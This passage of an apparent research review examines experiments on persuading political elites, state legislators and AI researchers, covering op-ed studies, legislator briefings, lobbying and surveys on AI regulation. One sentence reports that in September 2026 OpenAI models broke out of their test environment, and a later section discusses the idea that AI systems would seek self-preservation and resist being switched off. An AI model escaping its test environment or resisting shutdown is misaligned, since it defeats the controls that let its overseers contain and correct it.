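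The article's abstract describes the op-eds as "marginally more persuasive among the mass public", but the effect on the public was twice as large as the effect on elites. "Marginally" does fit some of the results, since the two groups moved equally far on the main Amtrak question and the Wall Street gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. The veterans op-ed, however, moved the public by 0.77 points on its main question and elites by 0.05.

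For two of the op-eds, whether elites moved at all depends on whether opinion is measured by a single question or by the composite scale, which includes related questions. Rand Paul's article made elites significantly more favourable to a flat tax but had no clear effect on the composite. The veterans op-ed had a significant effect on the composite but no clear effect on the single question. Elites who had read about Amtrak also moved 0.13 SD toward the libertarian view on veterans, almost as far as the 0.15 SD among those who had read the veterans op-ed, so there is little evidence that the veterans op-ed itself persuaded elites.

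The finding that elites moved about half as far as the public also depends heavily on which op-eds the study used, since there were only four. Elites moved about a third as far as the public when the Wall Street op-ed is excluded, and nearly three-fifths as far when the veterans op-ed is excluded instead.

The op-eds raised agreement with the author by 12 percentage points among elites and 20 among the public. The cutoff for agreement is again the online workers' median, so these figures can't show what share of elites initially agreed with an author. The public's figure includes the climate op-ed, which elites weren't shown. For the four op-eds shown to both groups, the public's simple average is about 23 points, so the effect on elites is again roughly half as large. The Wall Street op-ed raised agreement by 26 points among elites and 28 among the public, while the flat-tax op-ed raised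 it by 2 points among elites and 20 among the public.

### Why elites might move less

Before running the experiment, Coppock and colleagues predicted smaller effects on elites than on the public, because people who follow politics for a living have heard more arguments and hold more stable opinions. They treat an opinion as a weighted balance of the considerations a person has in mind. In a simple version of this model, several different causes could produce smaller effects on elites.

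Suppose someone's opinion on a 7-point scale is the simple average of the arguments they have in mind, each scored on the same scale. Their opinion is currently 4, and an op-ed makes two arguments that each score 7.

| Reader | Points already in mind | New points taken from the op-ed | Opinion afterwards | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reader | 6 | 2 | (6 × 4 + 2 × 7) / 8 = 4.75 | 0.75 |
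| Has a firmer opinion | 14 | 2 | (14 × 4 + 2 × 7) / 16 = 4.38 | 0.38 |
| Already knew one of the two points | 6 | 1 | (6 × 4 + 7) / 7 = 4.43 | 0.43 |
| Skipped half of the article | 6 | 1 | (6 × 4 + 7) / 7 = 4.43 | 0.43 |

The last three readers all move about half as far as the first, for quite different reasons. The experiment measured only the shift.

Other surveys make it plausible that elites hold firmer opinions than the public. Dür, Huber and Mateo (2026), in *Compensating the losers*, asked 625 legislators in 19 European countries how governments should help people who lose out from trade, and compared their answers with the public's in three countries. For three of the four policies, economic ideology predicted the legislators' opinions better than the public's. Olivera, Breunig and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for redistribution policies among politicians and citizens*, found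 that politicians' views were more polarised than citizens' in seven countries, even within the same party families.

The op-ed data only partly support this explanation. None of the four op-eds had significantly different effects on elite Democrats, Republicans and independents, whereas two did among the public. The elite sample was smaller, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected, but we might have expected elite Democrats to resist libertarian arguments more, because the elites had stronger party loyalties than the online workers. On the flat tax, elites' answers were more spread out than the public's (an SD of about 2.2 points against 1.9), as we would expect if more of them had taken sides. But on veterans, where the effects on the two groups differed most, the SD was about 1.4 in both groups and the average answers were almost the same. People can also be very sure of a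 moderate opinion, and the questions did not measure how sure they were.

Earlier exposure could explain the small effects on elites for the flat tax and veterans' vouchers. Policy professionals may have heard the case for these policies many times, and some may have read these very op-eds when they came out. But this explanation fits the Wall Street result badly. Elites moved 0.57 SD on that subject, though the argument that bankers steer money to productive companies can hardly have been new to a group that included bankers. The comparison of the two samples doesn't adjust for what participants already knew, so it can't show whether earlier exposure mattered.

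Elites spent slightly less time reading than the public on average, and *Errata* reports the difference for each op-ed. If hurried reading explained why elites responded less than the public, the gap in response should have been largest for the op-eds that elites rushed.

| Op-ed | Elites' reading time compared with the public's | Elites' effect as a share of the public's |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tax | 46 seconds less | 21% |
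| Wall Street | 29 seconds less | 82% |
| Amtrak | 26 seconds less | 60% |
| Veterans | 31 seconds more | 24% |

The flat-tax row fits the explanation that elites moved less because they spent less time reading, but the veterans row comes close to refuting it. Elites spent more time on the veterans op-ed than the public did, and their opinions moved a quarter as far. Reading time is a crude measure of attention, since a practised reader may need less of it and a page can stay open while the reader does something else. Even so, shorter reading time can't be the main explanation for the smaller effect on elites.

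Only one in fifteen people on the list completed the survey. Some wrote back that they were too busy or never took political surveys, and many journalists said their employers didn't allow it. Those who did take part may be unusually curious, in which case the true effect on elites is even smaller. They may just as easily be people with strong opinions they wanted to state, in which case the effect is larger. We can't tell which. The online workers also chose to take part, but they were paid, which gave them a reason to read carefully.

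The elites were also older, whiter, more often male and better educated than the online workers, and the published comparison doesn't adjust for any of this. Ordinary university graduates in their fifties might have changed their opinions as little as the elites did. One reason to suspect this is that demographic differences account for much of the gap between elites' and the public's opinions on foreign policy. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared the two groups on 1,504 matched survey questions from 1975 to 2018. The yearly correlation between their opinions ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 in the raw data, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographics.

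All of these explanations remain possible because the experiment randomized which op-ed each person read, but not whether that person was a congressional staffer or an online worker. The difference between the groups is therefore only descriptive, and it may reflect anything else that differs between them.

### Kertzer's 162 comparisons

The same 2022 article contains the broadest evidence on whether elites and the public respond alike. Kertzer collected 26 studies that ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the public in 39 of 162 comparisons (24%). Chance alone would produce about eight such differences. After Kertzer corrected for the number of tests, 19 differences (12%) remained significant. He concluded that elites and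 the public respond similarly far more often than political scientists tend to assume.

A non-significant difference between elites and the public is not evidence that they respond similarly, because the data may be just as compatible with a large difference as with none. In response to the Wall Street op-ed, for example, elites moved 0.13 SD less than the public, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.29. They may therefore have moved anywhere from slightly more than the public to about 40% less.

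That comparison rested on more than 400 elites in each group. Politicians are hard to recruit, and many experiments on them are far smaller. Take one with 50 politicians and 1,000 citizens, each divided evenly between a text and no text. If opinions have an SD of 1, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{25} + \frac{1}{25} + \frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{500}} \approx 0.29 \text{ SD}$$

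Such an experiment can reliably detect only a gap of about 0.8 SD or more, which is larger than the effect of any op-ed on any group in the 2018 study. If the true gap were 0.30 SD, the average for the four op-eds, the test would miss it roughly four times in five. Adding more citizens would barely help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 politicians. To show that two groups respond alike, researchers would have to set in advance a range of gaps small enough to count as negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it.

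### What the replication added

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, reviewed the studies one by one. They removed 23 of the 162 effects that were placebos, were unrelated to politics or only checked whether participants had noticed the treatment. They then combined similar effects from the same study, which left 90. Of these, 21 (23%) differed significantly between elites and the public after correction for multiple tests, about twice Kertzer's share.

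More than half of the removed effects came from the op-ed study, which supplied 16 of the 162. Of those 16, 12 were effects on subjects the op-ed did not discuss. An article about Amtrak would not be expected to change either group's opinion of Wall Street, so finding no gap there is not evidence that elites and the public respond alike. On the composite scales, the gap between the two groups was significant for three of the four op-eds on their own subjects and for none of the 12 other combinations. Counting all 16 together therefore makes the groups look broadly similar.

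Guntermann and Lenz suspect that the same problem runs through the whole collection in a milder form, because most of the treatments did very little to anybody. Only 28 significantly affected the public and only 30 significantly affected elites. (Their text gives the total once as 139 and once as 162, but they appear to have made these counts after combining effects, so the total should be 90.)

| Effects included | Share in which elites and the public differed significantly |
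|---|---|
| All 162, as Kertzer counted them | 12% |
| The 90 left after removals and combining | 23% |
| Those with a significant effect on the public (28) | 43% |
| Those with a significant effect on elites (30) | 63% |
| Those with no significant effect on either group | 7% |

If two groups both ignore a text, their responses are identical, and nobody has learned how either would respond to a text that worked.

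The 63% is probably too high, though. In a small elite sample, an effect has to look large to be significant, so the significant effects include some inflated by chance, and these will tend to differ from the effects on the public. The low power of small samples doesn't seem to explain everything either. Guntermann and Lenz found that the share of significant differences was only slightly higher, at 26%, in experiments with more than 50 elites. But 50 is still a small sample, since even with 100 elites, in the example above, researchers could detect only gaps of about 0.6 SD or more.

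They think Kertzer's count is robust, but that political scientists need more experiments with treatments that have an effect before anyone can say with confidence that the two groups respond alike. That seems right. Neither count shows which group moved further, because both include gaps in either direction. Many of the experiments also had nothing to do with persuasion. In one by Steven Rosenzweig, ordinary people expected voters to punish candidates who supported political violence, while politicians thought that violence might, if anything, help. That difference is important, but it concerns how politicians judge voters, not how easily an article changes their own minds.

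### Paired experiments since 2025

A few newer experiments also compare elites with the public, but none repeats the op-ed study. The closest is Rasmussen's *Shared Theories of Persuasion*, an experiment run in 2025 with politicians and representative samples of citizens in Denmark and Britain. Participants judged which of two arguments would be more persuasive, and Rasmussen then tested whether the arguments changed opinions on policy. In the preliminary results, both groups rated factual and moral arguments above emotional ones. The arguments did persuade people on average, but no particular feature reliably made them more persuasive. Politicians and citizens therefore seem to share beliefs about what makes an argument persuasive, but those beliefs seem to be of little use for choosing arguments that work. The preliminary results don't show whether politicians changed their opinions as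 much as citizens did.

Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, ran five experiments with about 300 American state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public. Three of the experiments varied only whether the participant's own party held the majority. Politicians and the public were similarly willing to bend the rules in their party's favour. When Bram asked about democratic rights in the abstract, politicians gave more principled answers than the public, as they had in surveys since the 1960s. So whether a gap appears between elites and the public can depend on how concrete the question is. Because the sample included well over a thousand politicians, these experiments are better evidence of similarity than most of the studies available to Kertzer, though they tested partisan self-interest and not the response to an argument.

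One experiment deals with a danger from AI. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked 117 British Members of Parliament (MPs) and two samples of the public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia. They randomly varied the threat Russia made to keep NATO out, including whether an automated system would launch the nuclear weapons. Both MPs and the public found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones, but only the public thought automation made an accidental launch significantly more likely.

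An effect can be equally strong in two samples but significant only in the larger one, so this result doesn't establish that MPs worry less about such accidents. If the researchers had divided the MPs among just three kinds of threat, each group would have had 39 people, enough to reliably detect only differences above 0.6 SD. The proper test compares the two effects directly, as Coppock and colleagues did for their op-eds.

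Elites also misjudge how the public responds. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) reports a paired experiment in which foreign policy elites underestimated how far endorsements and other cues from international organisations move public opinion. It also analyses surveys of 4,852 elites and 13,687 members of the public from 2004 to 2024, in which elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. An official may therefore wrongly dismiss a campaign as unable to move voters.

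### How the results fit together

The op-ed study found that elites moved half as far as the public, while Kertzer found that the two groups seldom differ. Both findings could be right, because a gap of 0.3 SD is too small for a typical experiment on politicians to detect, and no gap can arise when a text moves nobody. The op-ed study was better placed to detect a real gap because its treatments were unusually strong and its elite sample was unusually large. Moderate gaps may therefore be common but mostly undetected. Alternatively, elites and the public may usually respond alike, and these four libertarian op-eds may have been exceptions. The existing experiments can't rule this out, and Bram's results lend it some support.

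Elites are persuadable on either reading. All four op-eds moved them toward the author's view, though not always by a clear margin. Half of the public's effect is a reasonable first guess for policy professionals, but the share ranged from a fifth on the flat tax to four-fifths on Wall Street. The guess is less reliable for politicians. Kertzer's elites were mostly current or former public officeholders, whereas the 2018 sample mixed legislators with lobbyists, professors and stock traders, so its average effect may not describe any of these groups well.

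## What moves lawmakers

The legislators in the 2018 op-ed experiment answered survey questions, as did the politicians in many of the paired experiments that Kertzer collected. Campaigners usually want more from lawmakers than survey answers. A message might get the office's attention, so that someone opens it or agrees to a meeting. It might change the lawmaker's opinion, or lead them to sponsor a bill or vote differently. As with the public, one of these can happen without the others. A legislator might agree with a briefing on AI and still vote with the party, or sponsor a bill only as a favour to a colleague.

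Field experiments on legislators have mostly measured attention and public acts, because researchers can count clicks and signatures without a survey. They usually have to guess whether lawmakers' opinions changed between paying attention and acting.

### Getting a legislator to open an email about AI

The largest experiment on lawmakers and AI measured attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six emails. The control email contained only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Other emails contained either factual information about AI with a fact sheet or a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. The researchers also varied whether the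 email stressed economic and geopolitical questions or social and ethical ones, and they invited legislators to a webinar that December.

A legislator counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by about 30% over the control email, and expert information did about as well. Emails with an ethical framing were as engaging as those with an economic framing, regardless of the legislator's party.

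A 30% increase is hard to interpret without the control group's rate, which the researchers' published summary leaves out. If 10% of the control group engaged, the stories raised that to 13%, but if 2% did, they raised it to 2.6%. The size of the experiment gives a rough idea of which is more likely. If each version of the email went to about 1,200 legislators, a 30% difference between two versions would be hard to distinguish from chance unless at least about 7% of the control group engaged. With 7% engagement in the control group, including a story would engage one more legislator for every 48 emails.

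It's also unclear how much of the increase reflects interest in AI. One group got a link to a story, while the control group got a link to an organisation's website, which few people would find tempting. Some of the clicks may have come from staff rather than legislators. Nobody asked the legislators afterwards what they thought about AI, so the experiment supports putting a story in the email but doesn't show that stories change lawmakers' minds.

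Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were significantly more likely to engage. Those in well-staffed legislatures also engaged much more than those in poorly staffed ones, so emails may be a weaker way to inform the lawmakers who have the least help. The emails were sent a year before ChatGPT's release, when messages about AI were still fairly unusual.

### Fifteen minutes with a staffer

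The best evidence that information can change what legislators do comes from an experiment on bills about veterans. In 2015 Adam Zelizer, then a graduate student, worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans caucus of a Southern state legislature. He briefed 76 of the 99 members of the lower house on pending bills (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*). For each legislator, he randomly selected four of 16 bills and explained in person what each would change, what problem it addressed and what it would cost. The caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he told the legislators so.

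The main outcome was cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly adds their name to someone else's bill. The 76 legislators and 16 bills made 1,216 legislator-bill pairs.

| | Not briefed on the bill | Briefed on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator-bill pairs | 912 | 304 |
| Cosponsored | 74 (8.1%) | 41 (13.5%) |

The difference is 5.4 percentage points, or 5.0 after adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4). Zelizer often describes this as a 60% increase, which is true but sounds larger. In an interview for Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he instead describes it as one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill. Each meeting covered four bills in about 15 minutes, so this is roughly one extra cosponsor for every five meetings.

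Briefings could also reduce support. One bill contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected only after the briefings. Among legislators who had not been briefed on the bill, 93% voted for the corrected version. Support was 17 points lower among those who had been briefed. This is the experiment's only evidence about votes, and it is weak. An average of only 19 legislators received a briefing on each bill, so 17 points is about three people, and the result was statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

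The other 15 bills could not provide evidence about votes, because ten never reached the floor and five passed with no votes against. One that failed would have let students in military training keep a state scholarship for longer. Nobody seems to have objected to the idea, but it would have cost at least $200,000 a year, and persuading more legislators to sign the bill would not have funded it.

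Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, reports that the briefings persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, but not those who were unlikely to support it. The most likely explanation is that many legislators hadn't signed because they didn't know enough about the bill to risk signing, and the briefing removed that worry.

### The same information from a lobbyist

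A year later, Zelizer returned to the same legislature to test whether the messenger mattered. Some legislators heard from a legislative staffer and others from a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans and knew many of them. Both gave the same information about the same kind of bill. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) combines this experiment with three others in a Northern state, where the lobbyists worked for colleges.

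| Experiment | Lobbyist | Legislators | Contact | Outcome | Effect of lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | Citizen advocate for veterans | 81 | Meeting in the legislator's office | Cosponsoring | None detected |
| Northern state, first year | In-house lobbyist for a private college | 210 | Two emails on an issue | Tweeting support | None detected |
| Northern state, second year | The same lobbyist | 206 | Email and post | Tweeting support | None detected |
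| Northern state, final experiment | President of a colleges' association | 196 | Email | Tweeting support | Nobody in either group tweeted |

In the first three experiments, support was 1 to 3 points lower among legislators who received the lobbyist's information than among those who did not. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by more than 10 points in the raw data. However, two popular bills had by chance appeared too often in those briefings, and adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 4 points. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and that non-partisan staff may be more credible.

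That is plausible, but the data can't establish it. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) give adjusted estimates of 4.4 points for the staffer (standard error 3.7) and 0.7 points for the advocate (standard error 3.6), based on 992 legislator-bill pairs in the Southern experiment. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero or from the other. The advocate's true effect could have been anywhere from about −6 to +8 points, a range that includes the 5-point effect of the 2015 briefings.

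The Northern experiments provide even less evidence about lobbying in general. In the first two, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet, and only the treated group received the research report. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a one-page report to a request, not the effect of the request itself. Tweets on these subjects were also rare, with a support rate of 2.4% among legislators who got no report in either year. From that baseline, an experiment with 210 legislators and two issues could reliably detect only a rise of at least about 6 points, so it would probably have missed the effect of a report that doubled the number of tweets.

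Other researchers have found effects in particular circumstances. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbying increased legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took a legislator's staffer to dinner instead of meeting at the capitol. They also cite Yan, who found that a phone call from an interest group did not help its bill, while calls from constituents may have.

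### Telling lawmakers what voters want

*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* describes two field experiments in which Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to view an online dashboard of opinion in their own districts. Only 11% looked at it, despite repeated follow-up, although legislators who care about re-election should find such information more interesting than a budget estimate. Those who looked were no better than others at estimating what their constituents thought.

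An older experiment in New Mexico had a more encouraging result. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters about a spending proposal and, shortly before the vote, sent a random selection of state representatives the results for their own districts. Those representatives were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The New Mexico letters concerned one decision legislators were about to make, whereas the dashboard covered a range of subjects and required a visit to a website. A poll showing that voters in a district want AI regulated may therefore have little effect on lawmakers until there is a bill to vote on.

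### Legislators who follow their officemates

Most members of the Southern legislature shared a suite with one or two others, usually friends from the same party. Because briefings on each bill were assigned at random, Zelizer could also measure their effect on the officemates of legislators who received them. In *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) estimates that this indirect effect is 80% as large as the direct one. In the later interview with Grossmann, he says about 60%. At 60%, a briefing that raises one legislator's chance of signing by 5 percentage points raises an officemate's by 3.

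The briefings took place in weeks five to eight of a session of about 14 weeks. The legislators who received them began to sign in week eight or nine, and their officemates in week ten or later. This timing suggests that the officemates were influenced more by seeing what a trusted colleague did than by information the colleague passed on.

The exact percentage deserves little confidence. In the adjusted results for 2016 alone, the staffer's briefings moved the people briefed by 4.4 points and their officemates by 6.4. A briefing is unlikely to work better on people who didn't attend it, so the gap is probably due to chance. But a study of Congress also suggests that influence spreads between colleagues. Christian Fong, also interviewed by Grossmann, looked at members who joined a committee in the middle of a term. Colleagues who usually cosponsored their bills then voted with them about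 four more times per session on that committee's subjects. Committee seats aren't assigned at random, but Fong's focus on mid-term vacancies removes some of the obvious problems.

### How much the experiments disagree

The positive and negative results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, partly because most of the null results are too imprecise to rule out an effect like that of the 2015 briefings. The studies also measured different outcomes. Clicking has no downside for a legislator and signing a veterans' bill has little, but legislators may rarely tweet in support of a college's funding.

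The remaining differences probably have several causes. The setting may matter more than face-to-face contact, which can't be the whole explanation because the veterans' advocate met 22 of his 24 legislators in person. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the Southern state represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its veterans' committee, so Zelizer was supplying something legislators could not easily get elsewhere. In the Northern state, dozens of colleges were already lobbying on student aid during the final experiment, so one more email could add little.

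A technical AI bill that few people have heard of may resemble the veterans' bills. A short, neutral briefing from someone inside the legislature could win support from members who have no objection but don't understand the subject. A well-known bill that companies are fighting is more like the student aid budget. Zelizer expects smaller effects on contested subjects, where legislators already know more.

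### What legislators and local officials think about AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,028 elected officials from counties, towns and townships, about half in spring 2022 and the rest a year later. Of these, 54% said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, so there is plenty of room to inform them.

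| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. An 18-point rise in a year is far larger than the effect of any message in the experiments above, which suggests that events can produce much of the change in opinion that campaigners seek. But the two surveys questioned different people, and many other things happened that year. The rise was larger among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant.

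*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, was published in January 2026, but its survey of state legislators was conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, as a follow-up to the email experiment. Only 129 legislative offices replied, about 2% of those invited. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But the parties disagreed about how to regulate it, with 67% of Democrats wanting formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

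The most recent survey is smaller still, with 40 Ohio legislators answering anonymously in March 2026 (Axios, *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, 2026). Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI and 7% wanted the states to, while Republicans preferred the states by 40% to 28%. Those percentages match a split of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7% is one person. The poll reasonably suggests that many Ohio legislators are undecided, but it supports few other conclusions.

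### Where the parties divide

Jacobson and colleagues also followed four AI laws through state legislatures, and these cases suggest that a frame that attracts attention may still lose votes. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on algorithms that assess defendants before trial first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased, but some legislators denied there was a problem. The supporters then argued instead that the algorithms were a "black box" nobody could see inside, and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado in 2021, a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

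The Idaho legislators changed the bill as well as its framing, dropping the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. They may have voted for it because it was weaker, not because transparency persuades Republicans better than fairness does. A comparison with Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition has a similar problem. That law won some Republican votes after six academics testified for it. No academics had testified on the insurance bill, but ten insurance associations had opposed it or asked for major changes, so academic testimony may not explain the difference in Republican support.

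These cases qualify the email experiment's finding that ethical messages engage both parties equally. Legislators of either party may click on a story about a wrongful arrest, but that is different from voting for a specific requirement. In Illinois, a bill requiring companies to report the race of job applicants lost Republican votes that an earlier bill requiring only notice and consent had won.

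Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for bipartisan cooperation is narrowing as AI becomes attached to older disputes. The laws passed in 2026 only partly support this. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, of which 31% had sponsors from both parties, almost the same as the 32% in 2025. Six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar. Fortune (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite President Trump's warning six months earlier not to, though with narrower bills than before.

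The parties divide more clearly over frontier models. California and New York, both controlled by Democrats, passed safety laws for frontier developers in 2025, and by July 2026 only Illinois looked set to follow. Legislators of both parties therefore seem willing to act on child safety, as the message rankings suggested they might, but there is little sign so far that concern about child safety leads Republican states to regulate frontier models.

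### Briefings on extinction risk

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned lawmakers to receive a briefing on AI, or calls and letters from constituents about AI. The available evidence is campaigners' own accounts, which have no control group.

The most detailed account comes from ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures, and asked them to support a statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met agreed. Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, after 140 introductory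 briefings.

Staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and these public commitments proved them wrong. But lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore the invitation, and some might have signed if they had just received the statement by post. The number of supporters also grew much faster than the number of briefings. García Martínez attributes this to introductions by existing supporters, emails from constituents and more visible harms such as deepfakes, so the briefings alone don't explain all 100 signatures. Signing a statement is also easier than voting against one's party on a bill.

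In September 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing with leading experts for fellow senators on AI's dangers. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes the plans. Any later change in the senators' positions would be just as hard to attribute to the briefing.

A campaign that can meet only a few lawmakers a week could run a proper test without much difficulty by approaching them in random order and using those still waiting as the control group. If an approach persuades one lawmaker in three to sign, and few sign without one, 60 lawmakers in each group would be enough to detect the effect. The main complication is that lawmakers who have been briefed may persuade colleagues who are still waiting, which would make the comparison understate the effect of the briefings. To reduce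 this problem, it would be better to randomize whole offices or groups of close colleagues.

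## What moves AI researchers and forecasters

Lawmakers and journalists who hear a warning about AI often ask AI researchers whether to believe it, so people worried about AI have tried to persuade researchers directly. Since 2022 they have also argued at length with skilled forecasters. The evidence on these groups is weaker than that on the public or on the elites in the 2018 op-ed experiment. Only one of the main studies randomly assigned arguments, and it was very small. The others asked people whether something had changed their minds, or compared their answers before and after a talk, a debate or several months of news.

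### Conversations and reading lists from 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates asked for their reactions to the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were divided on both. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

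These figures are impressive for one conversation, but they are hard to interpret. A researcher could truthfully report a lasting effect after becoming more worried, or after hearing the arguments properly for the first time and rejecting them. There was also no comparison group. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people asked said they had changed their mind about something, but that share is probably too high because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated.

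Gates and a colleague also ran a pilot study in 2022. They had 28 machine-learning researchers rate several introductions to AI safety by how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. The participants preferred technical pieces written for their own field. A series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first, and a long philosophical report by Joe Carlsmith came last. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and complained about speculation.

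The pilot measured approval, much as the MaxDiff test did with the public, so it doesn't show that technical writing persuades researchers better. Steinhardt's posts say little about catastrophe, which is the whole subject of Carlsmith's report, so researchers may have preferred the posts because they found less to disagree with. The texts also had different authors, so the ranking can't separate the effect of a technical style from that of an author's reputation. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and a researcher who called these dangers speculative in early 2022 might not do so now.

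### One small random test

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by Severin Field, reports the only randomized test of arguments on AI researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had distilled from 42 of Gates's interviews, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They then read a randomly chosen passage and rated the statements again.

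Three of the passages were warnings. The AI researcher Stuart Russell explained why AI might not do what people want, the computer scientist Bill Joy described the dangers of several technologies, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched a dramatic near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article on preventing malicious uses of AI, did not mention extinction and served as the control.

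Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and the four passages had similar effects. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist a short text. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Asking the same people twice helps, because much of the variation between them cancels out. Even so, if their answers before and after had a correlation of 0.8, the smallest difference between two passages that the test could reliably detect would be about

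$$2.8 \times \sqrt{2(1-0.8)} \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{22}+\frac{1}{22}} \approx 0.53 \text{ SD}$$

where 2.8 is the usual multiplier for detecting an effect four times out of five. The op-eds moved elites by 0.28 SD in 2018. Field's test would probably have missed an effect that size.

Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but it didn't produce a clearly larger shift in opinion than the others. Some readers of the warnings objected to forecasts that just extended a trend line. One compared this to assuming that transistors will keep shrinking past the limits of physics. These objections are similar to the complaints about speculation in the 2022 pilot, but neither study shows that removing the speculation would have changed anyone's mind.

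### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

Field's main finding is that experts' views on AI risk were related to how much they already knew about AI safety concepts. Those more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

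Many of the experts did not know these terms. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it fairly well or better, and 37% knew at least a little about it.

Field thinks some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, in which case explaining it could change minds. But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so their concern may explain their familiarity. People who work on AI safety, most of them recruited through a fellowship programme on the subject, also made up 9.3% of those who gave their occupation, which may be enough to produce the whole correlation between familiarity and concern.

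To see how, suppose that among everyone else, knowing the term has nothing to do with concern, and that the same is true within the safety group. The correlation across the full sample would then depend only on the share of safety researchers, $p$, and on how far they differ from the others in concern and in familiarity, measured in SDs:

$$|r| = p(1-p) \times d_{\text{concern}} \times d_{\text{familiarity}}$$

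Safety researchers were about 1.45 SD less likely than the others to call the risks overstated. If they were also 1.9 SD more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is plausible since they study the subject for a living, the correlation would be 0.23 (0.093 × 0.907 × 1.45 × 1.9). The data are therefore consistent with the possibility that teaching sceptical engineers the vocabulary of AI safety has no effect on their views. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

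### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, offers a different kind of evidence on familiarity, because the same people answered before and after hearing the arguments at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

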